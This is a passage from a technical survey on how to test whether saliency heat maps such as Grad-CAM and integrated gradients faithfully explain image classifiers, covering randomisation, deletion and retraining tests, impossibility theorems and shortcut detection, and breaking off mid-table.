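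Passing a randomisation test shows only that the map depends on the weights. A program could pass by using the weights to seed a random number generator and drawing the map from its output. Its maps would change completely with every new set of weights, but they would explain nothing. Grad-CAM passes, yet it can highlight a part of the picture that cannot affect the network's output. Sarpong and Commey therefore call the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient.

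When two methods pass, the one whose maps change more isn't necessarily better, because noise increases the change and activations that survive randomisation properly limit it. Passing with one network, picture set and display also doesn't show that a method will pass with another. Someone who relies on one kind of map can repeat the test by making the same maps, with the same colours, from a fully randomised copy of their own network. If colleagues can't tell the two sets of maps apart, the maps are no use to them as evidence about the network, whatever the correlations between them are.

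## Tests that remove evidence or plant it

A map that passes a randomisation test depends on the network's weights, but it may still mark the wrong pixels. Removal tests check the marked pixels by deleting them. If the map ranks pixels by how much they matter to a class, deleting the top-ranked ones should lower that class's score faster than deleting pixels at random.

### Deletion and insertion curves

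To draw a deletion curve, a program sorts the pixels by attribution. Starting from the top, it replaces them step by step with a filling, such as black, and records the network's output after each step. The area under the curve summarises the result:

deletion area = ∫₀¹ p(x without the top-ranked fraction f) df

Here p is usually the probability of the predicted class. A small area is better because it means the output fell early. An insertion curve starts from a picture made only of the filling and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is better. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko popularised both curves.

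The four-pixel network from the background section shows that the two curves can disagree. Its pixels are 1, 3, 2 and 5, and its class score is 8. Gradient × input puts the fourth pixel first, then the second, the first and the third. Occlusion-1, which zeroes one pixel at a time, puts the fourth pixel first, then the first, the third and the second. With a filling of 0, the scores are:

| Pixels deleted | Gradient × input order | Occlusion-1 order | Average over all orders |
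|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 9.25 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 8.33 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 5.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Area under the curve | 5.5 | 3.0 | 6.7 |

In the deletion test, gradient × input beats a random order but does much worse than Occlusion-1, because deleting the second pixel activates the middle ReLU and brings the score back to 8. In the insertion test, gradient × input does slightly better than Occlusion-1, with an area of 9.75 against 9.5, and a random order gets 6.7. The results also depend on the value that replaces deleted pixels. If the program used 5 instead of 0, deleting the fourth pixel would change nothing, because its value is already 5.

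### A weak match with occlusion

Selvaraju and colleagues checked Grad-CAM's faithfulness with a related comparison. They masked patches of a picture, recorded how much the class score changed, and computed the rank correlation between this occlusion map and each method's heat map. The averages over 2,510 photographs were:

| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
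| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |

They conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the network than the earlier methods. Its higher correlation supports this, but all the correlations are low. Squaring 0.254 gives 0.065, so the ranks in one map account for only about 6% of the variation in the ranks of the other. If the values in both maps followed a bell curve, the maps would put two random locations in the same order about 59% of the time, compared with 56% for guided backpropagation and 50% for unrelated maps.

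A low correlation between Grad-CAM and the occlusion map is not entirely due to errors in Grad-CAM, because the occlusion map is also imperfect. Masking one patch at a time misses evidence that several patches share, and the mask itself can affect the network's output.

### Pictures unlike the training data

The main objection to removal tests is that a photograph full of holes is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the picture is unfamiliar and not because the deleted pixels mattered. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on such pictures reached 63.53%, so most of the original fall came from the pictures being unfamiliar,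 not from lost information.

Their remedy is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They compute a map for every training and test picture, replace the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures. The further the new network's accuracy falls, the better the map. They tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three data sets, replacing from 10% to 90% of the pixels, and trained five networks for each combination. They also tried keeping the top-ranked pixels and deleting the rest, but this barely separated the methods.

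Hooker and colleagues justify retraining with an artificial example that also exposes retraining's main weakness. Each data point has 16 features, of which four carry information about the label, and the same strong random noise affects all 16. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones at the top. Without retraining, deleting features in this order quickly reduced accuracy, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy held until they began deleting the informative features.

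But a linear model can use the 12 uninformative features to estimate the disturbance and subtract it. The original model therefore did depend on them, and part of its fall in accuracy came from losing them. A retrained model doesn't need them, because it can compare the four informative features with one another. ROAR thus measures which pixels a new network needs, and the old network may have used different ones. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the two networks are different, and that accuracy may stay high because the remaining pixels repeat the deleted information.

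### Where the methods rank in ROAR

Gradient maps, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients all did worse than a random ranking, on all three data sets and at every level of deletion. They also did no better than a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector. With 90% of the pixels gone, the best and worst of the three methods differed by only about four or five percentage points.

The signs of the attributions cause part of this failure. Squaring the attributions before ranking made all three methods slightly better than random, and squaring can change a ranking only by discarding the signs. For integrated gradients, a strongly negative pixel counts against the class and so comes last in a signed ranking. A new network can still learn from that pixel, so leaving it in the image keeps the accuracy up.

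Two averaging methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. Both use 15 maps made from noisy copies of the picture. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the maps, and VarGrad takes the variance of the maps. Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better than random.

Hooker and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM or gradient × input, but two later papers ran ROAR with Grad-CAM on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are only 32 × 32 pixels. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), Grad-CAM was clearly among the best methods, while integrated gradients did poorly despite satisfying completeness and the sensitivity axiom. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM was again near the top, but 70% of the pixels could be deleted using integrated gradients before the retrained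 network lost any accuracy.

The second paper suggests that Grad-CAM may lead partly because its maps are smooth. When the researchers smoothed their own method's maps, it caught up with Grad-CAM. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) likewise finds that ROAR has a persistent bias towards blurry maps.

This is probably because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between adjacent pixels is 0.89, so a network can estimate a single missing pixel from those around it. Deleting pixels according to a Grad-CAM map removes whole regions, which leaves no nearby pixels to estimate from. Deleting them according to an integrated gradients map removes scattered pixels, and much less information per pixel. A fair control for Grad-CAM would therefore be an equally coarse random map rather than randomly scattered pixels.

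### Holes that give away the class

Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out another problem with retraining when they used ROAR: the new network can learn from the positions of the removed pixels. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so the removed pixels are on the object's side, and the retrained network can use their position to get the answer. Its accuracy therefore stays high, and the good map gets a poor score.

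Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured this leak on CIFAR-10 in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. They trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, which show where the holes are but contain no pixel values. With masks from a SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full pictures. A random mask contains no information about the class, so this leak may also help explain how a random ranking could beat integrated gradients in ROAR.

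They describe the leak with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the picture after filling. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. On the right, the first term is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third is the information the mask would add for someone who has already seen the filled picture. If all the holes have the same recognisable colour, anyone can recover the mask from the picture, so the third term is zero and the mask's information counts in full.

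The remedy is to fill in the missing pixels in a way that hides the gaps. Rong and colleagues set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where missing pixels touch, the program solves their equations together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't recognise the averages.

This filling made the tests much more consistent. A consistent test should rank the methods in the same order whether it deletes the most important or the least important pixels first. The rank correlation between those two rankings was −0.01 with a constant filling and retraining, and 0.61 with the new filling. Retraining also became almost unnecessary, as the correlation between rankings with and without it rose from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most important pixels were deleted first. Rong and colleagues therefore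 leave retraining out, and call their test ROAD, for "remove and debias". Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 65 minutes with ROAR.

The new filling also changed the ranking of the methods. For both orders of deletion, the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients came first and plain integrated gradients second, ahead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues had found nearly the reverse, but they used larger images, so the filling may not be the only cause. The comparison covered eight variants of integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, but not Grad-CAM or gradient × input.

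Consistent rankings can still share an error. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* finds the bias towards blurry maps in ROAD as well.

### Networks trained to accept deletions

In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) change the network rather than what fills the deleted patches. They train it on images with deleted patches, so that the test images resemble its training data, and then compute attributions for that same network and test them on it. They delete one patch at a time and check whether patches with higher attributions cause larger drops in the output. In a comparison of 23 methods, raw attribution values did better than earlier studies had suggested, and the network's design consistently affected the scores.

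This avoids ROAR's mismatch between the network that produced the map and the network being tested. However, the result applies to a specially trained network, and anyone explaining an ordinary classifier has to assume that the methods behave similarly there. Like the occlusion maps, the test also misses shared evidence.

### How much the filling matters in practice

In 2026, several groups used removal tests to check Grad-CAM on specialised classifiers. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) reports one of the clearest successes, using a small convolutional network that recognises 38 hand signs. Ahmed and Syfullah blurred pixels in 200 test pictures and compared Grad-CAM with a random ranking.

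| Ranking | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 |
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 |

Grad-CAM's lead is large, although it removes a whole hand while the random ranking scatters its deletions. Grad-CAM++ drew tighter maps around the fingers and did worse. Ahmed and Syfullah conclude that the network uses the whole hand and that the sharper map therefore leaves out evidence. To support this, they multiplied each picture by its map, which cut the predicted probability by 54% for Grad-CAM and 97% for Grad-CAM++. Broad maps have an advantage on this measure because they leave more of the picture visible.

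A study of breast scans shows how a bad filling can hide such a difference. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested a vision transformer that classifies magnetic resonance scans as showing a malignant lesion, a benign lesion or no lesion. They filled the deleted patches with black, with white or with the lowest brightness in the scan. They also tried attention masking, which stops the transformer from using a patch. The figures are deletion areas, so lower is better.

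| Filling | Random | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Lowest brightness in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM is hardly distinguishable from random, but with attention masking it does far better than random. The black and white fillings were outside the range of brightness in the test scans. All the results for black are close to one third, the average that a three-class model would get if its output no longer depended on the scan. The first few black patches probably disrupted the model so much that it hardly mattered which patches they were.

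Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the most principled choice because it removes a patch without replacing it. The leading method still depended on how much of the deletion curve was counted. Grad-CAM tied with Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines attention maps with gradients, over the whole curve, but the rollout method was slightly better over the first 30% of deletions (0.110 against 0.117).

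HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM with every filling. Its guarantee of faithfulness doesn't cover this transformer.

Much of Grad-CAM's success came from knowing which class to explain. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged its maps over all three classes, using absolute gradients, the area under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random baseline of 0.512. Methods that produce one map for all classes are therefore at a disadvantage in such comparisons. The classifier was only 57% accurate, and the results come from a single task.

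### Differences between architectures

Factories use similar classifiers to inspect silicon wafers for patterns of faulty chips. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, compared four networks on wafer maps of 64 × 64 pixels. They used Grad-CAM for three. For the fourth, a vision transformer, they used Attention Rollout, which multiplies the attention maps of all the layers. The table gives deletion areas for one trained copy of each network.

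| Network and method | Filled with zeros | Filled with blurred pixels |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet-18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |

Attention Rollout leads by a wide margin when pixels are replaced with zeros but falls to third place when they are blurred, where the ResNet comes first. Jia and colleagues prefer zeros because the empty background around a wafer has the value zero, and blurring a compact cluster of faulty chips may leave enough of it for the network to recognise. This is reasonable for wafers but doesn't apply to photographs, where a black pixel is part of the scene.

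Comparing deletion areas between networks can also mislead, because in some networks the class probability falls after almost any deletion, which gives even a poor map a small area. To check this, Jia and colleagues applied another method, RISE, to all four networks. RISE hides random parts of the picture thousands of times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the class probability high. When zeros replaced the deleted pixels, RISE's areas were between 0.09 and 0.13 for every network. So the networks responded similarly to a good ranking, and most of the gap in the table comes from the explanation methods.

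The Grad-CAM maps looked poor. For the ResNet, almost the same red patch appeared in the upper left corner whatever the defect. The rank correlation between the Grad-CAM map and the faulty chips was 0.04 for the ResNet and 0.02 for the DenseNet, compared with 0.32 for Attention Rollout. Low resolution may be one cause. For pictures this small, Swin-Tiny's last layer has a grid of 2 × 2 cells, so its map can only rank the four quarters of the wafer.

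On larger colour photographs of manufactured objects, Grad-CAM did much better, beating RISE on all three networks. On the ResNet, for example, Grad-CAM's area was 0.41 and RISE's was 0.89. Attention Rollout had the worst area of the four native methods on these photographs (0.77), yet its maps overlapped most with the actual defects. So a map can match what an inspector would mark and still rank pixels poorly by their importance to the network.

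A more accurate classifier doesn't necessarily have more faithful maps either. In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026) saved VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network, at ten stages of training on each of three subsets of ImageNet. This gave 90 model states with accuracies from about 10% to 80%. For Grad-CAM, they correlated the attributions of deleted pixels with the resulting change in the output. This correlation showed no consistent trend with accuracy in any of the three architectures.

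As VGG-16 became more accurate, its Grad-CAM maps concentrated on fewer places and varied more when the picture was slightly disturbed. The faithfulness measure did not show that the more concentrated maps were better explanations, though a user might take them to be. Göller and colleagues report that explanations of ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny became more faithful with training, in tests with and without retraining, but that result is for CRAFT, a method that breaks activations down into concepts, and not for Grad-CAM.

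### Evidence in a known place

An experimenter can plant evidence and check whether the map highlights it, instead of deleting evidence whose importance is unknown. The grids of four photographs described earlier work this way, as do backdoor benchmarks, which train a network to respond to a hidden trigger.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) combined planting with removal in *FunnyBirds*, a data set of computer-drawn birds. Each bird has a beak, eyes, wings, feet and a tail, and the combination of parts determines its species. Because a program draws the pictures, it can redraw a bird without its wings and leave no hole to fill. The researchers measure the importance of the wings by the change in the network's output, then compare it with the attributions inside the wings. A method that works on cartoon birds may do less well on photographs with natural backgrounds.

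Grad-CAM scores similarly on removal and planting tests when the evidence is one compact region, such as a signing hand or one photograph in a grid. The scores can differ when Grad-CAM highlights pixels that have no effect, as it did in the masked VGG-16. That error changes a deletion curve only slightly if the pixels that matter rank higher.

The results for integrated gradients vary more, from below random in ROAR to close to the top in ROAD. Both results make sense if its pixel values are noisy but their pattern over larger areas is informative, as the grid tests also suggested. This report has no ROAR or ROAD results for gradient × input, but it did worse than guided backpropagation in the occlusion test by Binder and colleagues.

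### A shortcut that is no longer in the picture

In the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision*, Birchfield (2026) trained a convolutional network to tell cats from automobiles, using 300 CIFAR-10 pictures of each. Birchfield also trained a second network on the same pictures after adding a white 5 × 5 pixel square to the top left corner of every automobile picture. The second network's accuracy was 98.0% on test pictures with the square and 63.0% on pictures without it, so it relied on the square. The first network scored 83.5% with the square and 86.5% without it.

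Birchfield then counted how often the hottest point of each map fell on the square's exact place.

| Network | Test pictures | Gradient map | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | With the square | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the square | With the square | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with the square | Without the square | 56% | 92% |

The first two rows are good evidence for both methods. A random point would land in that area 2.4% of the time. The ordinary network's maps didn't highlight the conspicuous square, so the maps weren't simply marking whatever stood out. The removal test agrees with the planting test here, and the removed area can be filled in perfectly because the picture without the square is the original photograph.

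The 92% is harder to interpret. Birchfield takes it as a sign that Grad-CAM is the more trustworthy detector, because it exposes the shortcut even in pictures that don't contain it. That is useful as a warning about the network, since a developer who saw nearly every map peak in the same empty corner would have good reason to investigate.

The same peak may be wrong as an explanation of a single prediction. Grad-CAM multiplies its weights by activations, so a filter that responds only to the square should add nothing when the square is absent. Some other filter must have been active in the corner, perhaps one that responds to the edge of the picture. If the network averages its feature maps before the final layer, Grad-CAM is exact for each grid cell, and the corner did raise the score. If the network takes their maximum instead, averaging the gradient can make Grad-CAM highlight cells that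 contributed nothing. The count also depends only on where each map is hottest, so a very weak response in the corner would count as much as a strong one.

A removal test could settle whether the network used the empty corner. If replacing that corner with one from another ordinary photograph leaves the class score unchanged, the network didn't use what was there, and the peak only marks a place where the square would have changed the score.

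## What a heat map entitles its reader to conclude

According to Taimeskhanov and colleagues, a heat map is usually taken to mean that the network used the highlighted areas for its prediction. The word "used" is unclear, because a red patch in the empty corner of Birchfield's pictures could mean either that the corner raised the score or only that a white square there would have raised it.

### Four meanings of "use"

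The claim that a network uses a region can mean any of these:

- *Dependence:* the region enters the computation, so some change to its pixels, perhaps a large one, would alter the class score.
- *Sensitivity:* a slight change to the region in this picture would alter the score.
- *Necessity:* removing the region would change the network's decision.
- *Concept:* the network responds to what a person sees there, such as a tumour or an animal's fur.

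These can differ even in tiny networks. The score ReLU(x − 3) depends on x, but at x = 2 neither a slight change nor setting x to zero has any effect. A slight change at x = 2 also has no effect on the saturating score 1 − ReLU(1 − x), but setting x to zero lowers it from 1 to 0. In the earlier example of a cat photograph, the cat score was 3·fur + 2·whiskers and the dog score was 3·fur + 2·snout. The cat score is sensitive to the fur, but removing the fur lowers both scores by 3, so the label is still "cat". The filter that the example calls "fur" might also respond to any fine texture, including carpet.

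| Method | What a high value supports |
|---|---|
| Gradient map | A slight change to the pixel would change the score |
| Gradient × input | An estimate of the drop in the score if the pixel went to zero, exact for a linear model |
| Integrated gradients | The score depends on the pixel, which accounts for this share of the difference from the baseline |
| HiResCAM | The grid cell added this much to the score, exact if one linear layer follows |
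| Grad-CAM | The same as HiResCAM if average pooling and one linear layer follow, otherwise none of the four meanings for certain |
| Occlusion | Replacing the region with this filling lowers the score |

If integrated gradients gives a pixel a non-zero attribution, the network's output depends on that pixel, apart from numerical error, because the derivative must be non-zero somewhere between the baseline and the picture. The output may also depend on a pixel with zero attribution, since the pixel may equal its baseline value or opposite derivatives may cancel. A Grad-CAM heat map doesn't establish that the output depends on the pixels it highlights, as the masked VGG-16 showed.

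Occlusion comes closest to showing that a region is necessary for the network's decision, but hiding a region can lower the score without changing the predicted label, so the user also has to check the label. No method in the table tests whether the network uses a particular concept. The viewer names whatever is at the location the map highlights.

### Faithful maps and plausible maps

A faithful map reflects what the network computes, while a plausible map looks right to a person. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, make a similar distinction for pathologists. An explanation has "causal validity" if changing the marked region changes the prediction, and "causability" if it helps a pathologist reach a clinically meaningful understanding. A map that marks the edge of a slide may have causal validity without causability.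 Innani and colleagues hold that clinical trust requires both. An implausible map can still be very useful if it is faithful, because it exposes a fault in the classifier.

Many studies score a map by its overlap with a hand-drawn outline of the object. Draelos and Carin argue that overlap can't measure faithfulness, because the network may rely on the background. Measuring faithfulness would require comparing the map with the locations the network used, which people don't know and so can't outline by hand. Using the object's outline instead assumes that the network always relies on the object, which is what the map was supposed to check. Asking people how closely a map fits the object has the same flaw, because they are in effect estimating the overlap.

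Faithfulness can be established by a proof or by a test designed so that the correct answer is known in advance. Rao and colleagues designed such a test by giving each cell of a grid its own classifier, so Draelos and Carin go too far in concluding that only a proof will do. Either is a much better standard than whether the heat map outlines the object.

Medical papers still often measure plausibility. For *PulmoX-Net*, a classifier of chest X-rays, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps of correct predictions and gave them an average plausibility of 4.39 out of 5. They found that 95% of the maps corresponded at least partly to the expected abnormality. They also saw attention to artefacts in 9%, which is more informative because the predictions were correct, so accuracy alone would not have raised the suspicion that the network used artefacts. The clinicians could judge only where the colour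 was, so it would take a separate test to show whether the network relied on those places.

### Equal attributions, opposite behaviour

A user may also want to know how the output would change if a feature changed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that a large family of methods can't answer this reliably. For example, a user who sees only the attribution can't reliably tell whether the output rises or falls when one feature changes within some distance of its present value.

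The theorem applies to every method that is complete and linear. With several baselines, completeness is defined relative to the model's average output on them. Bilodeau and colleagues call a method linear if, whenever the model's output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone. This definition differs slightly from the earlier linearity axiom. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method that computes Shapley values, usually with training examples as baselines.

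If the output depends on only one pixel, the two properties leave no freedom. The attribution must be the output at the pixel's value minus the output at the baseline. Let the pixel be 0.8 and the baseline black, with the value 0. The following four scores are all within reach of a small ReLU network:

| Score | At 0 | At 0.8 | At 0.9 | Attribution | Derivative at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 |
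| 3x − 4·ReLU(x − 0.4) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | −1 |
| 2x − 2·ReLU(x − 0.4) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.8 − x + 2·ReLU(x − 0.4) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

The pixel has the same attribution in the top three rows, but brightening it raises the score in one, lowers it in another and has no effect in the other. In the last row, the score changes exactly as x does near 0.8, yet the pixel's attribution is zero. A positive attribution therefore doesn't mean that increasing the feature would raise the score, and a zero attribution doesn't mean that changing the feature would have no effect.

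The general proof works in the same way. Take any behaviour near the present value, continue the function outside that range along a straight line, and choose the slope so that the output at the baseline produces whatever attribution is wanted. For any two behaviours that a user hopes to tell apart, there are then two models with the same attribution, say 0. Suppose that a user who sees 0 answers "falling" with probability h. This user is right with probability 1 − h about the rising model and h about the falling one. If p is the user's lowest chance of success over all rising models, and q the lowest over all falling ones, then

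p + q ≤ 1

A coin flip also achieves a total of 1. The proof requires a baseline outside the range of changes in question and a class of models that includes such bent lines, as ReLU networks do.

The theorem doesn't make the attributions wrong. In the top three rows, turning the pixel black lowers the score by 0.8, and this is the comparison that integrated gradients makes. The mistake is using that number to predict the effect of other changes, such as making the pixel slightly brighter.

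Bilodeau and colleagues contrast these methods with the plain gradient, which they say always succeeds if the changes are small enough. But their proposition uses one size of change for all models, and no single size works for every model in a rich class. A score may be flat around an input of 0.8 and start to climb at 0.81, so the derivative at 0.8 is 0 even though raising the input by 0.02 raises the score. The gradient does correctly give a particular model's response in the limit of tiny changes. Integrated gradients can fail even in that limit, as the second row shows.

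A worst-case result might not matter in practice, so they also looked at typical models. For scores of the form a·xⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a normal distribution and suitable baselines, the attribution and the derivative have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five tabular and three of small images. They moved single features by up to 10% of their range and recorded whether the output tended to rise and whether it varied unusually widely. Integrated gradients and SHAP predicted these outcomes hardly better than chance in almost every experiment. The gradient did much better on some of the tabular data sets, but no method clearly beat chance on the images.

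Each feature in the pictures was a single pixel. People reading a heat map look at patches, where noise from neighbouring pixels can cancel, so these experiments provide weaker evidence about regions than about pixels.

### Grad-CAM and the theorem

The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM has no baseline, its values don't generally add up to the score, and its final ReLU breaks linearity. XGrad-CAM comes closer to meeting the theorem's conditions. Fu and colleagues designed its weights to make the values add up to the score, but the values do so only approximately.

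The theorem does not cover Grad-CAM, but Grad-CAM fails even in networks too simple for the theorem to apply. In the earlier 2 × 2 example, the activations 2, 0, 0 and 4 and the weights 3, 0, 0 and −1 gave the Grad-CAM map 1, 0, 0, 2. Changing the weights to −1, 0, 0 and 3 leaves their average at 0.5, so the map stays the same. Yet the top-left cell's contribution to the score changes from 6 to −2, and the bottom-right cell's from −4 to 12. HiResCAM gives the correct contributions in both networks. So does integrated gradients applied to the feature map, because a linear layer is too simple for the theorem to apply.

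### Adding assumptions or asking the network

Taimeskhanov and Garreau attribute the negative result to very general assumptions, and knowing more about the network justifies some inferences. If the derivative for a pixel hardly changes between the baseline and the picture, its average is close to its value at the picture, so integrated gradients describes well how the score responds to small changes in that pixel. If the derivative varies more but never changes sign, and a pixel with a positive attribution is brighter than in the baseline, then brightening it slightly can't lower the score, though it may leave the score unchanged.

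A user would have to check these conditions, which are doubtful for common classifiers with a black baseline. The wide gap between gradient × input and integrated gradients on VGG-16 implies that the derivatives change greatly between the baseline and the input.

The other remedy is to change the feature and run the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that repeated runs can detect a response with any desired reliability if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. The same limit doesn't make the attributions reliable, because the bent lines in the proof can stay within it. In their example, a ten-pixel watermark matters if changing its pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs detect over 90% of such cases without false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this search is infeasible for a whole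 photograph.

Most users have a narrower question, whether a particular region affects the output, and answering it may take only one extra run of the network. Someone who suspects that the network relies on a hospital tag can cover the tag, or paste it onto another scan, and see whether the output changes. The heat map is then useful for choosing which regions to test.

### Rankings that change with retraining

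Even a perfectly faithful map describes only one trained network. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated features can meet three demands together:

- It is faithful: if a model gives one feature more importance than another, the ranking does too.
- It is stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
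- It is complete: it places one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the score.)

When two features carry much the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies more on the first, and another run a model that relies more on the second. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable is unfaithful to one of them. This proof depends on the premise that training produces such disagreements. Caraker and colleagues show that it does when the data and the training procedure treat the two features symmetrically. Either feature is then equally likely to rank higher in a given training run. In their survey of 77 public data sets, 68% had unstable rankings.

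Caraker and colleagues give the example of a credit model that uses income and the debt-to-income ratio. Over 20 training runs, each of these two features can come out as the main factor about half the time, so the reason a bank gives a rejected applicant may depend on a random seed. They recommend averaging importance values over 25 or more models and reporting ties.

The theorem concerns a feature's overall importance in a model, not the map of a single picture. Such maps are likely to have a similar problem, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. A map that marks the left edge of a lesion may be accurate for this network, while a retrained copy uses the right edge. The map would then be poor evidence about which part of the lesion indicates disease. A hospital that retrains its classifier also needs new maps.

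### Trust, and a classifier of doctors and nurses

The Grad-CAM paper offers early evidence that maps help people judge a network. In its trust study, described earlier, crowd workers favoured VGG-16 over AlexNet by 1.27 points with Guided Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with guided backpropagation. VGG-16 was the better network, with an average precision of 79.09 against AlexNet's 69.20, and the workers preferred it without seeing either network make a mistake.

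However, the study compared only one pair of networks and can't distinguish between two explanations of this result. The maps may have conveyed how reliable each network was, or the workers may have preferred tidier maps, which happened to come from the better network. Testing an accurate network with untidy maps, or a poor one with tidy maps, would help separate the two. The high rating with guided backpropagation is a reason to take the second explanation seriously, because that method's maps barely change when the network is randomised.

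The same paper describes how maps helped to find a bias. The researchers trained a VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 pictures for each word from an image search engine. The network did well on other pictures from the search engine, but its accuracy on the test pictures was only 82%. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network often labelled female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of pictures per class the same, and the retrained network reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set.

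The researchers got a useful idea from the maps, but the errors and the retraining did most to confirm it. A red patch on a face shows at most that the network relied on the face. The viewer infers that the network used gender, but the patch would be in nearly the same place if it had used an expression or a surgical cap. Counting the errors separately for men and women would have revealed the problem without any map, if someone had thought of gender.

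### Shortcuts nobody suspects

People can count errors or cover a tag only if they already suspect a shortcut, so heat maps would be most valuable for finding shortcuts that no one has thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether they can do this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and name dog breeds. In some training sets, one class always came with an artificial signal: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the signal if adding it to pictures of other classes changed more than 85% of the predictions to the class it had accompanied, and as ordinary if it changed no more than 10%.

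They compared maps by structural similarity (SSIM), where they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak resemblance and values above 0.75 as strong. The ideal map marks only the tag. These are the results for integrated gradients:

| Comparison | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that relies on the tag, tagged pictures, against the ideal map | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary network, tagged pictures, against the same ideal map | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
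| The two networks against each other, untagged pictures | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

The top row shows that the maps can confirm a suspicion that a network relies on a visible tag, at least for hands and dogs. The middle row shows that they can also raise false alarms. For dogs, the maps of a network that ignored the tag resembled the ideal map almost as closely as those of a network that relied on it. The SSIM may exaggerate this resemblance, because two maps that are blank nearly everywhere score as similar regardless of what they mark. In Birchfield's experiment, the ordinary network's maps never peaked on the white square.

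The bottom row shows the case of a developer who doesn't know about the tag and has only clean pictures. On the study's scale, the maps of the two networks were only weakly similar, so relying on the tag did change them. But two ordinary networks might differ as much, and a developer normally has one network and nothing to compare it with. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal a signal the developer doesn't already know about. For the blurred background, the maps were unreliable even when the signal was known.

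They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median answers for a classifier that relied on a shortcut:

| Explanation shown | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told |
|---|---|---|
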